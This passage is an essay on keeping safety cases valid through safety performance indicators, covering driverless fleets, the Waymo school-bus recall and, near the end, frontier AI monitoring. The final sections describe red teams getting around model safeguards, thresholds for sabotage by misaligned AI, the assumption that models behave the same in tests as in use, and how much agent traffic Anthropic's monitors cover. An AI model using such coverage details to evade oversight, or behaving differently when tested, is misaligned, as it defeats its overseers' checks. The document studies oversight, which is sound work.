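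A change to one part of a safety case can require changes elsewhere, which *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls a ripple effect. If the retrained software takes a tenth of a second longer to process each image, the stopping distance from 40 km/h grows from 18 to 19 metres. The developer then has to correct the claims about braking and count detections at less than 19 metres as misses. UL 4600 therefore calls for developers to review their indicators at each update, even when the update seems unrelated to measurement.

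The developer must also decide how much of the old evidence still applies. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise a tendency to reuse all of it or none of it. Several industries accept a changed system if it is no worse than its predecessor, but their rules don't specify how much weight to give that judgement when new data arrive. The fleet's record of braking in daylight is probably still relevant after the retraining, but its record of detecting people at dusk comes from software that the developer has replaced.

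According to Nouri, Berger and Törner, companies may combine several changes into one release because each needs an analysis of its effects. This saves work but delays the fixes. It also makes the results harder to interpret, since a drop in misses at dusk could come from the retraining or from another change in the release.

### Checking that the violation has stopped

After the release, each recording has to identify the software version that produced it. Suppose the new software misses 1 person in 10,000, as claimed, but 15% of the pedestrians still encounter cars running the old version, which misses 6 in 10,000. The fleet would then average 3.5 misses a month instead of 2, and the chance of a violation would be about 14% instead of 1.7%. Engineers who pooled the data from both versions could easily conclude that a successful fix had failed. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy therefore include a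 monitor that detects cars running software the developer has not approved.

A partial fix is harder to recognise. If the new software only halves the miss rate, to 3 in 10,000, the fleet will average 6 misses a month and have a 45% chance of staying within the threshold of 5. One good month is therefore weak evidence that the cars meet the claim again. The developer could instead allow no more than 8 misses in two months or 11 in three, each with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. The partial fix would pass the two-month check 16% of the time and the three-month check 5% of the time.

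The developer can test the new software during those months without exposing pedestrians to the full risk, because it still counts misses at the longer distance while the cars stay at 30 km/h. It should also compare results from similar conditions, because dusk falls earlier in the afternoon by December, and the people at the crossings may then include more schoolchildren and fewer commuters in dark coats.

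### Why the loop should keep a safety case valid

A developer that relies on this process is making a further claim, that its indicators will keep the safety case valid. Ratiu and colleagues set out the argument for that claim, which they consider implicit in UL 4600. It has three parts:

- **Define.** The developer has enough lagging indicators to capture every incident, loss and near miss involving the whole vehicle, and enough leading indicators to predict losses in time. Together they cover the important parts of the safety case, and the developer updates them when the vehicle or its environment changes.
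- **Collect and analyse.** The developer gathers violations reliably, looks for the root cause of each one and watches for trends. After a lagging indicator's violation, it updates its estimate of the risk. After a leading indicator's violation, it assesses what harm could follow.
- **Respond.** The developer revises the safety case and its indicators, restricts or changes operations, and updates the vehicle's software or training data.

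They then look for ways this argument could fail and propose 11 challenges to it. Their eight meta-SPIs are meant to detect such failures, including failures of the developer's responses. Four of the strongest challenges would apply to the dusk fleet as follows.

| Challenge | How it could arise at dusk | Sign of trouble to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | A car hits someone although every measured quantity is within its limits | A loss, or a violation high up in the safety case, with no violation lower down |
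| Late warning | November's violation arrives while engineers are still analysing October's | A repeated violation before the analysis of the previous one is complete |
| Unknown cause | Engineers cannot tell whether the light, the clothing or the camera caused the misses | A violation with no conclusive cause |
| Ineffective response | The cars keep missing too many people after the retraining, or hit someone despite the lower speed limit | Further violations after a fix or restriction |

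Gaps in coverage require new indicators, and unexplained violations require better diagnostics. If violations arrive faster than the engineers can analyse them, the developer should take emergency measures at once. If a restriction fails, the developer should impose a tighter one and may have to ground the fleet.

The meta-indicators make it harder to ignore a loop that isn't working, but they have weaknesses. The clearest sign of incomplete coverage is a loss, so it may come only after someone has been hurt. The indicator for unknown causes works only if engineers admit that they haven't found a cause, and a manager may prefer a plausible guess. An ineffective response can also go undetected by chance, as the example of the half-effective fix showed.

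Ratiu and colleagues leave the reliability of data collection unchallenged because they consider it less uncertain. That seems too optimistic for cars with many owners. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy note that the necessary information may have to come from manufacturers, fleet owners, independent garages and private individuals, possibly in several countries. Any of them could fail to report a problem.

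The scheme is a proposal that has not been validated in the field. Ratiu and colleagues call it an initial step and plan to validate the meta-indicators in future work. The argument is a useful list of what a developer needs to show, but it is not evidence that any developer's feedback loop prevents injuries.

### From dynamic safety cases to standards that learn

Safety engineers have long known that a safety case can become outdated and no longer describe the real system. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney describes a perception that companies get a safety case approved and then forget about it. He considers this unfair but agrees that safety cases have traditionally been static. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli quotes a warning about "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety" from the inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod,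 a British military aircraft.

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed a safety case that changes along with the system. As Habli explains it, engineers identify the main sources of doubt in the argument, monitor data that bear on them, analyse how the data affect their confidence, and respond. Some responses could follow rules written in advance. One of his example rules removes the parts of an argument that depend on an assumption about traffic density if that assumption proves false. Another assigns an engineer to inspect the evidence urgently when confidence in a claim falls too low. A similar rule about street lighting could have alerted the dusk fleet's developer as soon as the lamps began to come on late.

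Ratiu and colleagues object that this early research did not explain concretely how to define the monitors or respond to violations. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy later supplied a method for choosing what to monitor. Before release, engineers ask what could defeat each element of the safety case once the system is in service. They write down the evidence that would show this had happened, then decide what to measure and what reading should trigger a review.

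For example, one claim in their safety case for a driverless car is that the test cases are sufficient for the conditions in which the car will drive. Camera images with light levels outside the tested range would count against that claim. If the city's lamps were the problem, monitoring light levels might have warned the developer about the unlit streets before the cars missed anyone. Other triggers in the same example include a camera that has not been calibrated for more than six months and a laser scanner that stops providing data.

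The method gives a reason for each monitor, which improves on measuring whatever data happen to be available. But engineers can only write down challenges they can foresee, so the method offers less protection against an omitted hazard such as the condensation. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate it with a simplified example and leave tests of its effectiveness in operation to later work.

Cârlan (2023), in *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop*, describes commercial software from Edge Case Research, the company where Koopman and Wagner worked when the first edition of UL 4600 appeared. The software updates the status of claims as new data reach their indicators. Cârlan is describing the company's own product and does not test whether it makes vehicles safer. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that work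 alongside people, found that practical applications of dynamic safety cases were still scarce.

Johansson and Koopman (2022), in *Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering*, extend the idea from one company's safety case to safety standards. They argue that standards should link the safety case to engineering practices, and those practices to results on the road. Field data could then show that some required practices contribute little and that others are missing. They want future standards, including ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for faults in electronics and software, to adopt this approach.

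In the dusk example, the developer may have followed every rule for checking its training data and still ended up with too few images of people in dark coats. If several companies had the same experience, the committee behind the standard would have good reason to change the rule. The committee would need companies to share their data, which they may not want to do, and it would need to separate the effect of one practice from everything else that differs between companies. It should be especially careful about dropping practices, because one that prevents accidents may look unnecessary when there are few accidents.

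### Whether the loop excuses early release

A company could misuse this loop by releasing its cars too early, letting the public find the defects, and calling the resulting near misses field feedback. In *Maturation path for safety & security practices* (2022), notes from a workshop talk, Koopman places a cycle of driving, crashing, fixing and driving again among the early stages of safety practice. A feedback loop without a sound initial safety case would be little better than that cycle.

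Erdogan, Strandberg and colleagues (2024) describe strong business reasons for frequent software releases and consider them essential for automated driving. In *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) review the literature on combining such releases with safety work, and note that accident reports show companies sometimes choosing speed over safety. They propose treating safety as a prerequisite and moving quickly only within that limit, but find that several problems remain open.

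Koopman and Wagner accept less confidence at release in exchange for stricter monitoring afterwards. They say that even 10 billion simulated miles and 10 million miles of flawless test driving would leave doubt about rare events. But they still require the developer to show before release that the expected level of safety is acceptable, using as much testing and analysis as is reasonably practicable, rigorous engineering and a strong safety culture. They also warn against setting low initial goals in the expectation that later updates will fix the bugs. Johansson and Koopman likewise propose field feedback for "an initially safe deployment".

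This is a sound reply to the objection, but it leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. Suppose the safety case allows one serious injury per 10 million km. Before release, the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the true rate is 0.5 and a 10% chance that it is 4. The expected rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 4 = 0.85$$

This expected rate is within the limit, even though there is a 10% chance that the cars are four times as dangerous as the safety case allows. If the developer put that chance at 20%, the expected rate would be 1.2 and it could not release the cars, so a slightly optimistic estimate can determine whether the cars are released.

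The acceptable amount of uncertainty also depends on how quickly the developer can find and fix problems. If the fleet drives 10 million km a month and the cars turn out to have the higher rate, a developer that fixes the problem within three months can expect 12 serious injuries in that time, compared with the 3 that the safety case allows. A developer that takes a year can expect 48. A developer that asks to release its cars with less certainty should therefore be able to show how quickly it has found and fixed earlier problems, for example during a small pilot.

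An assessor could also check whether the safety case still supports release without any of the planned updates. The assessor may count monitoring and emergency speed limits, because they are in place from the first day, but should not count a fix that engineers have not yet written.

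## What driverless fleets and their regulators measure in practice

The dusk fleet is fictional, so all its claims, thresholds and violations are visible. Companies that run real driverless vehicles publish much less. Aurora and Waymo both describe how they measure safety, but not in enough detail for an outsider to check a claim against its indicator. Regulators mostly receive reports of individual crashes, which are useful but do not show whether a safety case still holds.

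### What Aurora discloses

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) came out shortly before the company planned to start running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston. It describes safety performance indicators as metrics that signal potentially elevated risk. For the truck, Aurora may draw on scenario test results, speed and acceleration, distance from other road users, system faults and reaction times. For the company, it may draw on property damage, inspection and maintenance results, and measures of safety culture. The list doesn't show which of these data sources Aurora has turned into indicators.

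Aurora gives one example, hard braking. A single hard stop may have prevented a crash, so the company looks for a rate of hard braking that rises or departs from past experience, and then investigates why. This method is closer to aviation's alert levels than to a threshold derived from a claim, so it could miss a slow rise, as those alert levels can. Aurora does not report whether hard braking predicts crashes for its trucks.

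Elsewhere in the report, Aurora defines its indicators as data-based metrics for monitoring and assessing safety performance. This is almost word for word aviation's former definition, and it includes neither a threshold nor a claim. Aurora writes that its indicators support many claims in its safety case, and it has published the general framework of claims from which it builds a safety case for each use. But the report does not show which indicators support which claims, give any thresholds or disclose any violations.

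Aurora probably has stricter measures internally. Before each driverless launch, it sets an acceptable level of performance, and a board of senior managers reviews the results. If the truck fails a requirement in testing, the company can fix the problem, reduce the risk or have the board accept the risk. Most safety programmes allow for accepted risks, but to judge how much the thresholds constrain Aurora, an outsider would need to know how often the board accepts a failed requirement.

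### What Waymo discloses

Waymo applies twelve acceptance criteria before it issues a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, a summary of a longer paper, the criteria together help to establish that the cars meet their stated requirements, that they perform well where and how they will be used, that their known risks are under control, and that monitoring is in place to catch new ones. A steering committee and a Safety Board check that the remaining risk is in line with targets the company set beforehand.

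This is closer to UL 4600 than Aurora's description is, because Waymo fixes the targets in advance and feeds the criteria into its safety case. But the article does not give the targets. Some of the criteria are qualitative, and nobody can say in advance which measurement would show that one of those had failed.

After release, Waymo analyses its crash data to check whether its predictions were right, and it compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. This comparison is a lagging indicator if the safety case claims that the cars crash less often than people do. Its precision depends on the number of crashes. If human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same distance and the fleet had 4, the fleet had 80% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from about 49% to 95%.

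There is even less evidence about deaths. At the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about two fatal events over Waymo's first 200 million driverless miles, and a fleet exactly as dangerous would have had about an 11% chance of having none. The American rate also includes rural roads and motorways, so it is a rough benchmark for a taxi service that works mostly in cities.

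| | Claims | Metrics | Thresholds | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | General framework published | Kinds of data, with one example | Not in its report | Not in its report |
| Waymo | Criteria described in outline | Crash rates | Targets exist, but the article gives no figures | Some faults become public through recalls |

Both companies have understandable reasons not to publish their thresholds, which would help competitors and might help the other side in a lawsuit. But this means outsiders usually learn about a failed claim from an accident or a recall. A crash comparison will not reveal every such failure either. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses, but its crash rates did not change because the cars hit nobody.

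### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

In Texas, drivers approaching a school bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped. Waymo's cars usually slowed or stopped, but some then drove on while children were getting on or off.

Waymo explained the cause in a filing that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The new software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo had used the feature before without this problem, so testing the feature and the new prediction method separately might not have revealed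 it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo begins releasing the software, which most cars receive in mid-September |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later attributes to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 20 November | The Austin school district demands that Waymo stop driving at school times |
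| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | Another car passes a school bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

### Who noticed, and how long the fix took

Waymo reported that its field monitoring found the event of 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In October its engineers analysed an increased rate of such events and identified the cause. The company was therefore tracking something very like an indicator, a count it could compare over time. The filing does not show whether Waymo had set a threshold, or how high the rate had to rise before anyone investigated.

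NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta that stopped for a school bus, then steered around the front of it and passed close to children who were getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The date, 22 September, matches that of the event in Waymo's filing, though the descriptions differ slightly. NHTSA knew of only this incident when it opened its investigation, but it judged that earlier ones were very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

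Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the Austin school district already had evidence in recordings from its bus cameras, but did not review them until the Atlanta case prompted it to. None of its bus drivers had reported Waymo's cars. Without the district's own cameras, the public record would have consisted mostly of what Waymo chose to disclose.

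Waymo decided on the fix 38 days after the first known event, finished installing it across the fleet at 56 days, and filed the recall at 79 days. In the first 56 days, at two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles, although only a small part of that was near school buses. Waymo issued the fix outside its normal release schedule, and eight weeks may be quick for a software company. But its engineers had identified the behaviour in October, and the chronology in the recall filing lists no limit on driving near schools while they worked on the fix.

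### Whether the fix worked

The school district did not think Waymo's software updates had stopped its cars from illegally passing school buses. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from Austin ISD's lawyers dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past the bus just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

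Those five violations do not establish that the new software failed, because some or all of the cars involved could still have been running the old version. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that cameras recorded all 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. Its assurance was premature, but judging whether the new version had failed would require knowing which version each car was running.

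Later violations are harder to explain this way. The Washington Times (2025) reported that school officials cited at least three after 17 November. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* in School Transportation News. By mid-January the total was 24.

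A test of this size could not have proved much even if the cars had behaved perfectly. Suppose they approached the buses 100 times and the new software still had a 1% chance of failing each time. The chance of seeing no failures would have been 37%. The test also took place in a car park, without the traffic and parked vehicles that might confuse a car on the street.

The district's count of violations does not show clearly whether the rate fell, and the fix may have helped a good deal or hardly at all. The count rose from 19 in mid-November to 24 in mid-January, five more in about eight weeks. If about three of those weeks were school holidays, the old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about eight violations. With eight expected, there would be a 19% chance of seeing five or fewer even if the rate had not changed.

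Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, while the district had counted 19 violations by 14 November. Waymo's figure leaves out at least seven of these. Some may have happened before most cars received the faulty software in mid-September, and those probably had another cause. Waymo may also have attributed some later ones to something else.

### A wrong answer from a remote agent

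One violation after the fix certainly had a further cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes this violation, which happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but does not regulate. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a question to a remote agent, a person who can give a car information or advice, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

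The software fix was for a case in which the car wrongly decided on its own to clear the way for a bus. Here the car had stopped correctly, but a person gave it the wrong information. Better software might still have prevented the violation, for example by keeping the car stopped while its cameras detected an extended stop arm. But a developer that tested only for the earlier fault could have found it completely fixed and still had cars passing school buses.

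Five human drivers passed the same bus, and Waymo might argue that its cars break this law less often than people do. Its Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall. Cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or nearly 200 a week over about 36 school weeks, so Waymo's 1.5 a week made up about 0.8% of the total. Whether its cars did better than people depends on their share of all encounters with stopped buses. If that share was 2%, they broke the law less than half as often as the average vehicle, but if it was 0.2%, they broke it about four times as often.

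In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for the missing figure, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked which software version each car was running at the time of an incident, how Waymo learned of the incident, and which metrics and criteria the company used to assess safety. With this information the agency could calculate a violation rate for each version and compare it with Waymo's own criteria. Outsiders cannot, because NHTSA has kept even the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

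### What the regulator found a year later

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. NHTSA will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

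Cars kept passing school buses after the fix, according to both the regulator's records and the school district, but the fix may still have made this less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and NHTSA may have counted later incidents over a much longer period. For example, if there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 22 in the next 30, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. If the fleet also grew, the rate per mile would have fallen even more.

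Waymo's report of no citations since March is encouraging but limited evidence. A citation requires a camera or a police officer, and many districts may have neither near the bus. Schools also close for the summer, so the period includes fewer weeks of exposure than it seems to. The rate of passes per thousand encounters, taken from the cars' own recordings, would be much better evidence.

### Which claim failed

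Waymo's safety case is not public, so outsiders have to guess at its claims. It presumably contained something like "the car stays stopped for a school bus until the signals are off". The 24 violations falsified that claim as an absolute rule. If Waymo instead claimed that its cars pass stopped school buses no more often than human drivers do, the claim may still be true, but checking it requires the number of encounters. Whether the violations refute the safety case therefore depends on the exact wording of its claims.

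Two supporting claims probably failed as well. Any developer that updates its software needs to argue that the update has not made the car worse at something it used to do properly. The August release did make the cars worse, and Waymo discovered this only after they were back on the street. The January incident also counts against a claim that remote agents correctly answer a car's queries about school buses. A single count of buses passed would rise with any of these problems, but it could not be used to tell which one was responsible. To find the cause, the developer would need to split the count by software version and by whether an agent was involved.

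Waymo's response to the school district is open to criticism too. The district asked it to stop driving during the hours when buses run. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined because it believed the software fixes were sufficient. The fixes might have been sufficient for the fault it had found, but Waymo still had little field evidence that the new version worked. Pausing for a few hours a day would have protected children while it gathered more data from school buses elsewhere or in supervised tests.

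In two recalls in 2026, Waymo first restricted its cars. One recall concerned cars that might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA (2026) reports that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, while it was still developing the permanent fix. The other concerned cars that might enter closed construction zones on freeways, and NHTSA records that Waymo restricted freeway driving in response. Both responses match what Ratiu and colleagues recommend after a violation.

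Waymo's cars have continued to have trouble with closed roads. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The failure with police signals resembles the earlier one with school buses, since in both cases a car started moving again when it should have stayed stopped. The causes may be unrelated, but an indicator for the broader claim that the car stays stopped for as long as someone with authority requires it might have drawn attention to both.

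### Reporting a crash is different from testing a claim

American companies that operate automated vehicles have to report certain crashes to NHTSA under an order that the agency issued in 2021 and has amended several times. The 2025 amendment extended the deadline for reporting the more serious crashes from one day to five. For example, on 23 January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked vehicle near a primary school. She had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January.

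Such a report can start an investigation, as this one did, but it describes only one event. Turning crash reports into a safety performance indicator also takes the distance the company's cars have driven, the claim in the safety case that the crashes call into question, and the number of such crashes the safety case allows. The order does not require the company to report any of these.

The order would also have missed the school bus problem because it covers crashes and there were none, so NHTSA had to learn about it from the news. A duty to report violations of leading indicators would have covered the problem if the company had defined an indicator for staying stopped at a school bus. A regulator could instead require reports of particular traffic offences. This would be easier to enforce because it would not depend on the company's choice of indicators, but the regulator would have to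 think of the important offences in advance.

All of these duties depend on complete and honest reports. The robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it in San Francisco in October 2023 belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out that the car had then dragged the woman about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Because the car had recorded what happened, the regulator needed direct access to the recordings, or penalties large enough to deter omissions, rather than better sensors or more indicators.

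### British and United Nations rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses that problem by making it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety. The Act also requires the government to monitor the general performance of automated vehicles on the road and assess whether it is consistent with a published set of safety principles, which goes beyond collecting crash reports. But the government sets those principles, so a fleet could satisfy them even if a claim in the developer's own safety case were false. The 15 indicators that Perren and colleagues assessed were candidates for this kind of monitoring. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

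The UN's global rules, which require continuous monitoring, should have the most effect in countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, because the authority can make monitoring a condition of approval. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the United States would have to write any such duty into its own law. A duty to monitor is also broader than a duty to have indicators as UL 4600 defines them, because a manufacturer could collect and report a great deal of data without stating which result would make it withdraw a claim.

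### A safety case for driverless trucks

The United States has no federal requirement for a safety case, but Congress has considered one for trucks in the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion bill on roads and transport. A House committee advanced the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The bill would require makers of automated driving systems for interstate trucks to demonstrate the necessary skills through a safety case and comply with reporting requirements, according to Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026).

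Overdrive's summary lists the safety case and the reporting separately and does not mention indicators that connect them. The transport department would settle the details and would have two years to write the standard, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. A committee of advisers would report to Congress within a year, according to Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking*. The department could require each company to submit its indicators with their thresholds and report every violation. It could also accept a safety case at launch and then collect only crash reports, but then nobody outside the company would know whether the safety argument still held.

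The bill's sponsors hoped to pass it before the existing law expired on 30 September 2026, as The Trucker's *BUILD America 250 Act takes a step forward* reported. The Senate must also pass it, and Senate committees had not released their own text when Hettinger, Peters and colleagues (2026) described the bill in late May. Overdrive reported in late June that Congress was still working on it. If the present Congress ends in January 2027 without passing the bill, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

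Even if the bill became law at the end of 2026, the department might not finish the safety standard until the end of 2028. The standard would cover trucks and other commercial vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds, along with vehicles that carry many passengers or hazardous materials. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* notes that most robotaxis fall outside these categories, so the standard would not apply to cars like those that passed the school buses in Austin.

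## How general-purpose AI is monitored after release

Developers of general-purpose AI can see much of how people use their products, because most requests pass through the developers' own servers. Models that anyone can download are the exception. Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks for managing the most serious risks. But few of their published measurements have all the parts that a UL 4600 indicator needs: a metric, a threshold, a claim that a violation would be evidence against, and a duty to revise something after a violation.

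### Safety cases for AI models

Researchers only recently began to apply safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, made safety cases a research topic in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats the safety case as a document that developers keep updating, as UL 4600 does. The safety case should list the changes that would require a new version, such as further training or wider access. The main difficulty is scope, because a car's safety case covers stated streets and speeds, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and nobody can assess every possible risk one by one. The paper suggests that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead of for general release.

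The closest published proposal to a safety performance indicator comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, some of whom work at the Institute. They imagine an assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise expected harm above a threshold *T*. The developer checks this in three steps:

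1. A red team, people whom the developer pays to get around the safeguards, tries to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long this takes.
2. An "uplift model" converts those times into expected harm, using estimates of how long novices would keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed.
3. The developer compares the result with *T*, and repeats the exercise after release as new ways around the safeguards appear.

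The developer has to act before the estimate exceeds *T*, and one of the sub-claims is that it will correct a rising risk within a month. Suppose, with invented figures, that *T* is 10 expected deaths a year, and that the assistant adds 3 a year with its safeguards and 24 without them. If every safeguard failed, the year's total would be about 4.8 if the developer took a month to respond, and 13.5, which is above *T*, if it took six months. The argument therefore depends on the promise to respond quickly as much as on the red team's results.

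This proposal has a metric, a threshold, a claim and a duty to act. Its weakness is the metric, which is estimated from tests and expert judgement. UL 4600 recommends recalibrating leading metrics against actual harm, but catastrophes are too rare for a developer to do that here. The estimate also assumes that red-team members are on average more competent than real novices, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

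In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise most frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it passed its final tests. They want a safety case to start with design and training and continue until the developer retires the model. Their criticism applies less to Clymer and colleagues, who describe a developer that keeps testing after release, but that developer is hypothetical.

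### Capability thresholds and risk reports

AI developers organise their safety frameworks mainly around capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a dangerous capability that a model might gain, and the developer pairs it with the safeguards the model would then need. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both work this way.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns sabotage by misaligned AI systems, which act against their developers' intentions. Only the fourth, on automated research, has numbers. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably partly because of automation. Anthropic writes that it cannot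 yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

A model that crosses a capability threshold has become more capable and may need stronger safeguards. This is different from violating an indicator, because crossing the threshold refutes a claim only if the safety argument relied on the model lacking that capability.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that developers set thresholds for two kinds of indicator. Key risk indicators would track the model's capabilities and outside developments, such as criminals' use of language models. Key control indicators would track whether the safeguards work well enough. Key control indicators are closer to UL 4600's indicators, because a bad reading is direct evidence against the claim that a safeguard works. Companies do not always publish numbers even for key risk indicators.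 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a score of 10% for quantified risk thresholds because the framework named only categories of tests, not the specific tests or the results that would cause concern.

Anthropic's policy includes a duty to revise. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and either keep its safeguards as it described them or track and report noteworthy deviations. The chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic's April 2026 update on alignment risk also included a section on observations that could change its assessment. Naming such observations in advance is a step towards an indicator, but an indicator also needs a value at which the assessment must change.

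Outside reviewers can also test the argument. Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

The developer can also change the thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" an attacker to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said the new wording better matches the threat it is concerned about. That may be right, but a developer that loosens a threshold as its models approach it makes its record harder to judge. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports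 that, by Anthropic's account, its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold, so readers can at least see what difference the change made.

### What developers monitor in everyday use

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the data available after release into three kinds: how other companies build the model into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and harm result. Developers have the most data on use and the least on harm. For example, a developer can record a whole conversation about medicines without learning whether the user became ill.

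Misuse classifiers are programs, often AI models, that score requests and answers and block those that seem dangerous. Like the on-board monitor in a driverless car, a classifier acts on one case at a time and is not itself an indicator. A developer could build an indicator around it, for example by claiming that no more than 1 in 1,000 known attacks gets through and testing this every week. Slower classifiers can re-examine conversations later, and a developer can use the results to retrain the original classifiers.

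Published figures from this work are mostly counts. In the second half of 2025, banned users of Claude filed about 52,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3% of the number of appeals. These figures give some idea of how often bans were mistaken, but not of how much misuse the company missed. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) described misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Such case studies can reveal hazards that nobody had listed, but they cannot show whether misuse is becoming more common.

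Developers can also study use without staff reading individual chats. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that analysts see topics and totals. Clio is good for noticing unexpected uses that have become popular, but it is less suited to rare, severe events because it leaves out very small groups to protect users' privacy.

Agents, which are models that take actions such as running commands, need a different kind of review. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second Risk Report, lists how much of its internal traffic Anthropic monitored after the fact. One monitor covered all the answers with extended reasoning from common agent software. Another, which also received the prompts, covered 25% of the impactful actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic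 involving tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. Staff reviewed about 50 cases a week by hand.

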